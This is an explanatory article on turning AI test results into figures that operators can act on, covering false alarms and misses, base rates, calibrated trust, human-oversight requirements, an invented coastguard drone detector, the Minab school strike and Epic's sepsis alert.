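# Measuring AI performance for the people who operate it, and presenting the results so they can act on them

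## What operators decide, and why a single accuracy figure does not help them

To measure an AI system's performance, a tester runs it on cases with known answers and calculates the share it gets right, called its accuracy. Developers commonly publish this figure. It can help a developer choose between two models or a buyer rule out the worst products. Operators, however, work with a system that has already been chosen, and must decide what to do with it on a particular day.

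An operator is anyone who uses, supervises or can override a system while it does its job. Examples include a soldier whose gunsight labels an approaching vehicle as friendly or hostile, a ward doctor whose screen warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, and an office supervisor who watches a dozen driverless vehicles and takes over when one gets stuck. The term also covers a programmer who hands an afternoon's work to a software agent, an AI program that carries out a long task step by step, and checks on it now and then.

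The soldier with seconds to think and the programmer with hours face much the same decisions. Before starting, the operator decides whether to use the system at all, for example in fog or on a certain kind of patient. The operator then decides whether to accept, check or reject each output. If the system acts by itself, the operator also decides when to step in, and when to shut it off and do the work by hand.

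European lawmakers produced nearly the same list. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, requires that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly, decide not to use the system, override it, and stop it safely. The overseer must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. Knowing only that a system is 92% accurate does little to help an operator do any of this. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028.

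### A detector for people in the water

In an invented example, a coastguard station flies a camera drone over the sea after a boat sinks. Software divides the search area into sectors and either flags each sector as possibly holding a person or leaves it unflagged. An operator ashore watches the results and can zoom in on any sector, send a helicopter to it, or move on.

The system either flags a sector or doesn't, and the sector either holds a person or is empty, so each verdict has one of four outcomes. If the sector holds a person, a flag is a hit and no flag is a miss. If the sector is empty, a flag is a false alarm and no flag is a correct silence.

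Suppose the developer tested the detector on 200 recorded sectors, 100 with a person and 100 without. The detector flagged 90 of the sectors with a person, so its sensitivity, the share of real targets that it flags, is 90%. It also flagged 5 of the empty sectors, so its false-alarm rate, the share of cases without a target that it flags, is 5%. In total, it correctly flagged 90 sectors and correctly left 95 unflagged, which makes 185 right out of 200, or an accuracy of 92.5%.

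That sum counts 10 misses and 5 false alarms as 15 equal errors. A false alarm takes up some minutes of a helicopter crew's time, which matters, but few coastguards would consider it as bad as a miss, which can leave someone to drown.

Accuracy also depends on the base rate, which is how often the target occurs among the cases the system sees. In the test it was one half, because the developer built the test that way. In a real search it might be one sector in a hundred. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the detector would then be right in about 95% of sectors. A broken detector that never flagged anything would be right in 99%. Ranked by accuracy, the useless machine wins. (The base rate also governs what share of the alarms are correct, the detector's positive predictive value.)

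A designer usually chooses the alarm threshold, and the operator inherits it. The software gives each sector a score for how much it looks like a person in the water, and raises a flag when the score passes the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more people but also flags more whitecaps and floating debris, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both missed people and false alarms requires a better detector.

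### Trust, reliance and the fit between them

How an operator responds to a flag depends partly on trust, the belief that they can depend on the system in a given situation. Reliance is the act of following an output or leaving a task to the system. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that researchers still build on, distinguishes trust from reliance because the two do not always occur together. An operator may trust the detector but have no time to switch it on, or may doubt it but follow it anyway because they have four hundred sectors to clear before dark.

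The standard terms for unsuitable reliance come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting automation that could have helped. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often occur because the alarm threshold was set without considering how rare the event is. Research on AI now mostly uses "over-reliance" and "under-reliance", which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review, defines as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice.

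Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little both do damage. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for a day or more and ran aground. They contrast this with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Raising trust would have helped in the mills but made things worse on the ship, so Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust."

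This is called calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See credit the idea to Muir (1987) and to Lee and Moray (1994), and add two requirements. Trust should have resolution, so that a large change in the system's capability produces a large change in trust. It should also have specificity, so that it depends on the function in use and the current conditions. Suppose the detector works well on a flat sea and badly in chop. An operator who sees only a single overall accuracy figure may trust the detector the right amount on average but equally in both conditions, and so rely on it too much in chop and too little in calm.

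The evidence suggests that operators may not pick up the rest by using the system. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 members of the British public judged an AI's verdicts on 15 images of skin lesions. Their trust did not come to match the AI's performance any better as they saw more cases. Showing them beforehand that small distortions of an image could change the verdict a great deal did affect how well their case-by-case judgments matched the AI's performance. The participants were lay people, and 15 cases is little practice, but search operators have a further problem that practice does not remove. They learn of a false alarm as soon as someone looks, but may never learn of a person whom both they and the detector missed.

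Lee and See's review suggests that telling operators about a system's faults need not stop them from relying on it. Trust tends to depend on a system's worst behaviour, and a small unpredictable fault can harm it more than a large constant one. But people do rely on faulty automation when they know about the fault in advance, because they can work around it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists calibrated trust among the things to test during development, and says that results from particular AI tests are hard to generalize.

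Over-reliance and under-reliance can also occur in the same people doing the same job. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined teams that answered questions with AI help. They failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and they gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice in 1.7%. Both rates are low, but under-reliance jumped to 64.5% when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer. Skill at the questions did not predict skill at using the AI, and one of the stronger teams was among those that rejected too much good advice. Counting how often people agree with the system would obscure these patterns because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case where the person and the AI started with the same answer.

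Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a serious objection to making calibrated trust the goal everywhere. They argue that it suits problems with defined options and knowable right answers, and that researchers have applied it well beyond such problems. In their example, a hiker at a fork rightly trusts an AI's advice about which path is shorter, but needs help with a different question. When a storm breaks, the hiker finds no shelter on that path, slips and injures their head.

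The objection is strong for someone running a software agent on a loosely worded task, where people may disagree afterwards about what counted as success. It is much weaker for the detector, since a sector either contains a person or does not. Testing the detector will not settle whether to call off the search at nightfall.

### Two settings with the same accuracy

Suppose now that two coastguard stations run the same detector, and that one sets the threshold high and the other low. On the developer's 200 test sectors they get these results:

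| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 92.5% |
| Low | 100 | 0 | 15 | 85 | 92.5% |

At the high-threshold station, the operator should send the helicopter as soon as a flag appears and spend every spare minute looking through the silent sectors, because the missed people are there. At the low-threshold station, the operator should look at each flagged sector before launching anything and can leave the silent sectors alone, so far as a test of this size can justify it. An operator who moved between stations and kept the old routine would either send the helicopter to debris or ignore sectors with people in them, depending on the direction of the move. The accuracy figure is the same at both stations, so operators can't use it to tell which routine to follow.

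Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested almost this situation in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. One of these alarms sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which way their alarm erred.

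The students did adjust. Those with the miss-prone alarm responded to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect one. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm probably checked the gauge first, since they took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds of students with no alarm. Students with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge closely and overlooked only 5% of the failures that the alarm missed.

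The adjustment was not entirely rational, though. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was quiet and given the joystick their full attention, but their tracking suffered even then. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid, whereas the miss-prone aid had no reliable effect on this. One explanation the researchers offer is that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people dismiss the whole device.

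An earlier experiment, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), tracked the eyes of student pilots flying a simulated drone to see where their attention went. It used the researcher Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) and reliance in a narrow sense (leaving the raw data alone when the alarm is silent).

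When the pilots were busy and an alarm went off, those with an aid prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, while those with an aid prone to misses took 4 seconds. In quieter stretches, pilots with the miss-prone aid spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 11.3% for those with the false-alarm-prone aid and 13% for those with no aid. Under heavy workload, pilots with no aid caught 92% of failures, those with the miss-prone aid caught 58%, and those with the false-alarm-prone aid caught 42%.

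These percentages are rough because the 39 pilots were split into four groups and each met only ten failures. The alarm was also right only 60% of the time, and a better one would presumably do less harm. But in both experiments, misses made people look at the gauges more, and false alarms made them slower to respond to real ones.

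## Choosing metrics from the operator's decisions

The students in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues knew which kind of error their alarm made, and they adjusted their behaviour accordingly. A figure is worth giving to an operator if it has that kind of effect. Whoever chooses the metrics should therefore list the operator's decisions first, and only then consider what the developer can calculate.

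### From a decision to a measurement

Human factors specialists draw up such a list with goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals rather than the buttons they press. The analyst then breaks each goal into smaller ones, lists the decisions each requires, and writes down what the operator must know to make them well. That includes what the operator must perceive, understand and anticipate, which together make up situation awareness.

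At the coastguard station, the main goal is to get every survivor out of the water alive. One subgoal is to send the only helicopter where it will do the most good, so the operator must repeatedly decide during a search whether to launch on a flag or zoom in first. To decide, the operator needs to see where the flag is, judge how likely it is to be a person, and work out where that person will have drifted by the time the crew arrives. A developer may have considered only how likely the flag is to be a person.

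The next step is to write the question behind each decision in the operator's own words. For example, a developer's question, "What is the detector's precision?", becomes "When the detector flags a sector, how often is somebody there?" The quantity is the same, but an operator can see at once what the answer is for. Plain wording also makes it easier to notice when the question leaves out conditions that could affect the answer, such as today's sea state and the station's alarm threshold.

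Then the analyst chooses a measurement that answers the question and notes in advance which results would change what the operator does. Suppose a flag takes two minutes to check, so an operator who does nothing else can check 30 an hour. At 10 flags an hour, the operator has time left for the silent sectors, but at 40 the station needs a second person or a higher threshold. The operator would do the same thing at 12 flags an hour as at 10, so the test doesn't need to be precise enough to tell them apart.

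The last step is to delete any figure that wouldn't change what the operator does if it were twice or half as large. Overall accuracy fails this test, as the two stations with the same 92.5% showed. The area under the curve, a popular score for how well a detector separates targets from everything else across all possible thresholds, also fails because the operator works at only one threshold. The number of training images usually fails too. Developers and buyers who want these figures can keep them in their own documents.

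For the detector, this leaves six measurements:

| Decision | Operator's question | Measurement | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now or zoom in first? | When it flags a sector, how often is somebody there? | Share of alarms that are real | If few are real, zoom in first |
| Work alone or call for help? | Can I keep up? | Alarms per hour at this threshold | If there are too many to check, add a person or raise the threshold |
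| Leave the silent sectors alone? | How many people would I leave behind? | Misses per 1,000 silent sectors | If there are too many, search those sectors again by eye |
| Check before the crew takes off, or during the flight? | How long do I have? | Warning time, from the flag to the last moment a rescue can succeed | If time is short, launch first |
| Search at the flag or down-current of it? | How old is this picture? | Minutes since the drone took it | If it is old, move the search area or fly over again |
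| Use the detector at all today? | Does it work in this weather? | Known bad conditions, with the error rates in each | In those conditions, search by eye |

The age of the picture is easy to overlook. A current of one knot carries a person about 600 metres in 20 minutes. If sectors are 200 metres across and pictures reach the station 20 minutes late, a crew following a correct flag will search three sectors away from the person. A test on recorded images would not reveal this error, because it scores the detector on where the person was when the drone took the picture.

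### Machines that a person supervises

The detector only advises. Someone who supervises driverless vehicles or robots has to decide when to step in, whether it is safe to look away, and how many machines to take on, and these decisions need other measurements.

The most common metric is the number of interventions per hour or per kilometre. Suppose a vehicle needs help once every 100 kilometres and averages 25 kilometres an hour. It then needs help every four hours, so a supervisor with twelve such vehicles gets a call every 20 minutes on average. The rate per kilometre is useful to someone comparing routes, but someone planning shifts needs the rate per hour.

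A low intervention count can be misleading, because a supervisor who has stopped paying attention also intervenes rarely. Testers can avoid this problem by reviewing recordings and separately counting necessary interventions, unnecessary ones, and moments when the supervisor should have intervened but didn't.

Another measurement is the time a person needs to take over. It should run until the supervisor has the vehicle properly under control, which may be well after they first touch the controls. The average is a poor guide to whether the vehicle gives enough warning. Supervisors might need seven seconds on average but twelve seconds one time in ten. If the vehicle gives ten seconds' warning, those slower takeovers come too late.

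Robotics researchers use "neglect tolerance" for how long a machine can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Together with the time each intervention takes, it gives a rough estimate of how many machines one person can supervise, known as the fan-out:

fan-out = (time left alone + time per intervention) ÷ time per intervention

A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of ten. That is a ceiling, since it assumes that the robots take turns. If each of ten robots needs attention a tenth of the time, independently of the others, two or more need it at the same moment about 26% of the time. With five robots the figure is about 8%. In practice it would be worse, because a robot that has to wait goes on needing attention, and one lost radio link can stop several together. A better test gives supervisors different numbers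 of machines and records how long each machine waits for help. (A programmer running several software agents has the same problem, though an agent may work alone for hours.)

### Checklists from defence testing

Interviews for a task analysis describe the job as people do it now, so they can miss decisions that a new system will create, such as what to do if the detector suddenly flags every sector. Published checklists can help fill these gaps.

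The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has a 2024 framework for testing how people work with AI systems. It groups 13 concepts by whether the operator is observing, deciding or acting, and splits information quality into objectivity, utility and interpretability. The office still listed the framework among its resources in July 2026.

The detector's output can have some of these three qualities without the others. A flag may be correct and unbiased, and so objective, but have no utility because it arrives when the helicopter is out of fuel. A score of 0.83 may be correct and arrive in time, yet leave the operator unsure whether it means an 83% chance of a person. Each quality also needs its own test. Testers can check objectivity by comparing flags with what was in the water, and utility by seeing whether the flags improve decisions. To check interpretability,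 they have to ask operators what they think the display means.

DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) sets binding procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. It took effect in December 2024 and still seems to be in force, because the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) included it with no changes in its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, in July 2026.

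On people and machines working together, the manual requires testers to evaluate:

- the tasks the system is meant to do, and what might prevent it from doing them
- how usable it is
- how often it does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, how fast it responds and how much work it can handle
- how well users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was expected to work in
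- whether there is confidence between the user and the system
- whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm
- the instructions and resources that users receive
- how effective the person and the machine are together

The item on unexpected behaviour adds a row missing from the detector's table, for how long an operator takes to notice that the detector has gone wrong. The item on confidence is weaker because, as worded, an operator who completely trusts a bad system would satisfy it, when trust should match what the system can do. The manual sets no pass marks for these items, so each test team must still decide what is good enough. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until testing methods for them mature, so a team testing a chatbot-style assistant cannot rely on it.

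A workshop held in January 2021 by the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland produced a shorter checklist. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?* covers whether a tool is useful, whether it is usable and whether people use it appropriately. For the coastguard, the detector is useful if crews find people sooner with it than without it. It is usable if working with it does not wear the operator out. Operators use it appropriately if they neither dismiss real flags nor launch a rescue for every piece of driftwood it flags.

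A tool can perform well alone and still fail on the last of these. ARLIS cites two attempts by the US defence research agency DARPA to automate air operations planning. The military's planning centres never adopted the tools, reportedly because operators did not understand or trust the plans. The evidence is anecdotal, but a score for plan quality would not have predicted that outcome.

### The age of the data in the Minab strike

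None of the manual's items on people and machines covers the age of the system's information. Press accounts of a strike in Iran suggest that its age can matter more than anything the software recognises.

On 28 February 2026, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, over 100 of them under 12, according to Air Force Times. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that the wall separating them was built some time between 2013 and 2016.

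US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that brings intelligence together and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. Air Force Times reported that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. These figures date from 2024, so they may not describe the system in use in 2026.

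They may also have little to do with what went wrong. US records still classed the site as military. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt this unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. Software that recognised every object in a picture would not have corrected the record unless somebody had set it to look for changes. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they put down to a kind of human mistake common in war.

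Later accounts gave the software a larger role. *Pentagon investigators: US errors led to strike on Iranian school* (ifeng, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, US media reports from September on the investigators' findings. The investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI. Satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

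Three CNN sources gave a different account of the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different programs or staff, but they would require different remedies. If nobody saw a warning, the system should have displayed the age of the information. If officials saw warnings and went ahead, the procedure should have stopped them from approving the target until someone had checked it again.

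On either account, the person approving the target needed the date when someone had last confirmed the building's use. A "last updated" date would be a poor substitute, because a clerk can save a record again without looking at the site. The age of the newest picture would also be inadequate, because a recent picture helps only if someone examines it.

The pace of the work matters too. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Maven, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, or about one every 86 seconds over 24 hours. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Many people shared the work, so this pace does not show that they rushed. A commander who knew how many targets each reviewer handled per hour could have judged whether the reviewers had time to check old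 records.

All of this rests on leaks and outside reporting, because the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by mid-October 2026. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), the investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but by July military leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a partisan Crust News piece relaying Bloomberg's reporting, said the report had been nearly finished for months and would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest. The leaked accounts disagree about how much the software contributed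 but agree that the information was out of date.

### When the important figure is hard to get

Most of the figures in the detector's table are harder to obtain than accuracy. ARLIS acknowledges that the most important metrics are often the hardest to quantify. A team that starts from the operator's decisions could end up with a table full of blanks or guesses, while the developer's accuracy figure at least comes from a real test.

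In response, the workshop report recommends putting effort into better tests. Developers should study how operators work and write their needs into the requirements before anyone buys or builds the system. Testers should then match the tests to the context of use by running field exercises and war games, and by having the software log what operators do without disturbing them. The report also suggests simulating operators to explore dangerous or unusual situations cheaply, but says this needs much more research and should never completely replace tests with real operators.

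The report includes no trial showing that these recommendations work. How much they help depends on why a figure is hard to get.

Some figures are hard to measure because the event is rare. Suppose one sector in a hundred contains a person, and the detector has the 90% sensitivity and 5% false-alarm rate found in the developer's test. Only about one in 940 sectors without an alarm would then contain a person, so a crew would have to search hundreds of them to find a single miss. It takes much less work to run an exercise in which the coastguard puts 100 dummies in the water and counts how many the detector misses. The result is approximate because dummies don't wave or swim, but the test uses the station's own camera and stretch of sea.

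Other qualities, such as flexibility and utility, are hard to measure because they still lack clear definitions. The workshop acknowledged this, though it wanted testers to measure them. Testers can define them by going back to the operator's decisions. For the coastguard, flexibility might be the number of minutes it takes to redirect the drone and its detector when a second boat sinks.

An operator's thoughts are even harder to measure, but some of them can be inferred from behaviour. Wickens and colleagues could tell whether pilots believed an alarm by timing how long they took to look at the gauges, without having to ask them. Questionnaires on trust and workload can supplement such measurements.

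A station may not be able to measure whether the detector saves lives. Sinkings are rare, and they differ in weather, distance and the number of people aboard, so a fair comparison could take years. Exercises can show whether crews find dummies sooner, which is close to the real aim but not the same. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations, and recommends revising the metrics as a system and its missions develop. Until a station has a figure it can defend, it should write "not measured" in that row of the table. An operator who reads this about the silent sectors has a reason to search some of them by eye, but might decide not to after seeing a high accuracy figure there instead.

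## Converting test results into the rates operators will meet

The coastguard can calculate some of the missing figures in its table before the detector goes to sea. In the developer's test, the detector had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the station can also estimate the base rate, here the share of sectors that hold a person, it can work out what share of alarms will be real, how many alarms to expect an hour and how many people will be in sectors where the detector raises no alarm.

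An operator who sees a flag wants to know whether anyone is in the water. Sensitivity alone can't tell them how likely that is, because it is measured only on people known to be in the water. Altman and Bland (1994) made the same point to doctors in *Diagnostic tests 2*. They noted that a diagnostic test is meant to make a diagnosis, but neither sensitivity nor specificity (100% minus the false-alarm rate) gives the probability that the diagnosis is right.

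### How often an alarm is real

Sensitivity times the base rate gives the share of all sectors that produce a real alarm. The false-alarm rate times the share of empty sectors gives the share that produce a false one. The positive predictive value is the real alarms divided by all the alarms:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

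Half the sectors in the developer's test held a person, so the share of flagged sectors that held a person was 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. An operator who knew only the test would have good reason to launch the helicopter on every flag.

A real search covers mostly empty water. Suppose that 1 sector in 200 holds a person and that the detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same. Over 10,000 sectors, the operator would then get these results:

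| | Flagged | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the sector | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Empty sector | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

Of the 543 alarms, 45 are real, about 8%. A station that launched on every alarm would fly to empty water about eleven times for each rescue. About 1 in 1,900 sectors without an alarm has someone in it.

If the drone covers 100 sectors an hour, the operator gets 5 or 6 alarms an hour, and about one every two hours is real. At two minutes each, the checks take about 11 minutes of every hour, so one person can check every alarm before sending anyone.

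The same sum is quicker with odds. Dividing the sensitivity by the false-alarm rate gives 18, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, and a flag multiplies the odds that a sector holds a person by that number. One sector in 200 means odds of 1 to 199. A flag raises them to 18 to 199, which is 8% again. Other base rates give very different answers:

| Sectors that hold a person | Alarms that are real | Silent sectors that hold a person |
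|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the developer's test) | 95% | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1 in 87 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 200 | 8% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1 in 9,500 |

A station can estimate its base rate from the number of people missing and the area they could have drifted into. If ten people are missing, each in a different one of 2,000 sectors, the base rate is 1 in 200. The rate also varies within a single search. Close to the wreck it may be 1 in 10, in which case two flags in three are real and launching at once could make sense. Ten miles down-current, an identical flag may have a 2% chance of being a person.

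When targets are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on sensitivity. At 1 in 200, a detector that found every person but kept its 5% false-alarm rate would still be right in only 9% of its alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise the share to 15%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.5%. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that, because collisions are so uncommon, even a sensitive car alarm with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most of the times it sounds.

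Turri, Dzombak and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy*, argue that the more serious type of error depends on the mission. Their example is software that spots vehicles from above. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms could overwhelm someone making urgent decisions. During long surveillance there is more time to check alarms, so misses are the bigger concern. Their ranking of the errors seems right, but a long watch over a quiet area also has the lowest base rate of vehicles, so an operator there may see hundreds of false alarms before a correct one.

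### Day rates, night rates and the mixture in use

So far we have assumed that the detector does as well at sea as in the test. It may do worse, even with identical software, because the test may have contained a different mix of conditions.

Suppose that 80 of the developer's 100 sectors with a person came from daytime flights and 20 from night flights. The detector found 76 of the 80 by day, which is 95%, and 14 of the 20 by night, which is 70%. Together that makes the advertised 90%. This station, however, gets most of its calls after dark, and 70% of the people it searches for are in the water at night. To convert the figure, the station multiplies the sensitivity in each condition by the share of people it expects to meet in that condition, and adds the results:

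(0.30 × 95%) + (0.70 × 70%) = 77.5%

The detector would miss more than twice as many people as the 90% figure implies. The false-alarm rate needs the same adjustment, weighted by the share of empty sectors in each condition. Suppose the developer's 100 empty sectors were also split into 80 by day and 20 by night, with 3 false alarms by day and 2 by night. The false-alarm rates are then 3.75% by day and 10% by night, which average about 8% when 70% of the workload is at night. At 1 person in 200 sectors, the share of alarms that are real drops from 8% to under 5%, and the number of alarms rises to 8 or 9 an hour.

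The blended figures are useful for planning a month's staffing, but operators on the night shift need the night figures, because the blended ones average over different light conditions. On these numbers, at night 3 alarms in 100 are real and the detector misses 30% of the people.

Reweighting works only for conditions that the test covered and recorded. If the developer never flew in fog, no set of weights will produce a rate for fog. If the developer flew at night but did not record which images were taken then, the station cannot separate the night rate from the day rate.

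### How much a test of 200 sectors can establish

The night sensitivity of 70% is based on 20 people, and the night false-alarm rate on two false alarms. Another 20 people might have given 60% or 85% by luck alone. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would include the true rate in at least 95 of every 100 repeated tests. For 14 out of 20, the interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The detector is probably worse at night, but the station has little idea by how much.

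The overall figures are more precise, but the false alarm rate is still uncertain enough to change what the operator will face. For 90 people found out of 100, the interval is 82% to 95%, and varying sensitivity across that range changes the share of alarms that are real only from 7.6% to 8.7%. For 5 false alarms in 100 empty sectors, the interval is 1.6% to 11.3%. Across that range, the share of alarms at sea that are real falls from 22% to 4%, and the operator could get from 2 to 12 alarms an hour. Developers should therefore test on many more empty sectors, which are easy to collect because a drone films empty sea on every flight. With 500 false alarms in 10,000 independent empty sectors, the interval would narrow to between 4.6% and 5.4%.

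If a test of n independent trials produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. This bound, known as the rule of three, is safer to report than zero. For example, 300 trials without a failure allow a rate of up to about 1%, because if the rate were higher than that, a run of 300 clean trials would happen less than one time in twenty. The rule follows from the chance of getting through n trials without a failure, which is (1 − p)ⁿ when the failure rate is p. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3 ÷ n when n is large.

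The rule changes the advice for only one of the two coastguard stations, which use different thresholds. The high-threshold detector raised no false alarms in 100 empty sectors, which seemed to justify launching the helicopter on every flag. But its false-alarm rate could still be 3%. With 85% sensitivity and a person in 1 of every 200 sectors, only about one flag in eight would then be real, so the operator should zoom in before launching. The low-threshold detector missed nobody in 100 tries, and its miss rate could also be 3%. Even then, people are so rare that only about 1 in 5,600 of the sectors it didn't flag would contain one, so the advice to leave those sectors alone still holds.

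All of this requires independent trials, meaning that the result of one does not help to predict the result of the next. Video breaks that condition badly. Suppose the coastguard floats 20 dummies and the drone films each for half a second at 30 frames a second. The detector flags the dummy in all 300 frames, and somebody applies the rule of three to announce a miss rate below 1%. But frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same dummy on the same wave in the same light, so a detector that finds it in one will almost always find it in the next. The honest count is 20 dummies, which allows a miss rate of about 14%. (The rule of three gives 15%, as it is slightly pessimistic for small tests.)

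If testers know how closely the frames resemble one another, they can estimate how many independent trials the frames are worth:

effective trials = number of frames ÷ [1 + (frames per dummy − 1) × correlation]

A correlation of 0 means that the results from frames of the same dummy are unrelated, and 1 means that they are always the same. With 15 frames per dummy and a correlation of 0.9, the 300 frames give about as much information as 22 independent trials. Still pictures can have the same problem, because 100 empty sectors filmed on one calm afternoon have the same sky and sea state.

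### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals have done these calculations for several years for a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems sells the model to many US hospitals with its patient-record software. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction tool on more than 38,000 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021), the tool had a specificity of 83% and a sensitivity of 33%, meaning it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It flagged 18% of all patients, and 12% of those it flagged had sepsis.

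The low base rate explains only part of this. Dividing a sensitivity of 33% by a false-alarm rate of 17% gives a likelihood ratio of about 2, so an alert only doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis. An alert from the invented detector multiplies the odds by 18. The workload depended on how staff responded to repeated alerts. Sepsis was present in 12% of flagged patients, so staff who looked at each flagged patient once would see about eight for every real case. Staff who looked again every time the score passed the threshold, to catch sepsis beginning within four hours, would need 109 evaluations to find one case.

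Epic disputed the study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a company statement that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net, and that ward nurses and doctors would need a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Those patients matter, because a model adds little by finding people already under treatment. But the argument about the threshold answers only half of the criticism, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but also made the model miss more than the 67% of sepsis patients it was already missing.

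Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare them fairly, they set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | False-alarm rate | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
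|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version is better. At the same 60% sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients the old version flagged had sepsis. The alert burden is still heavy, because staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours.

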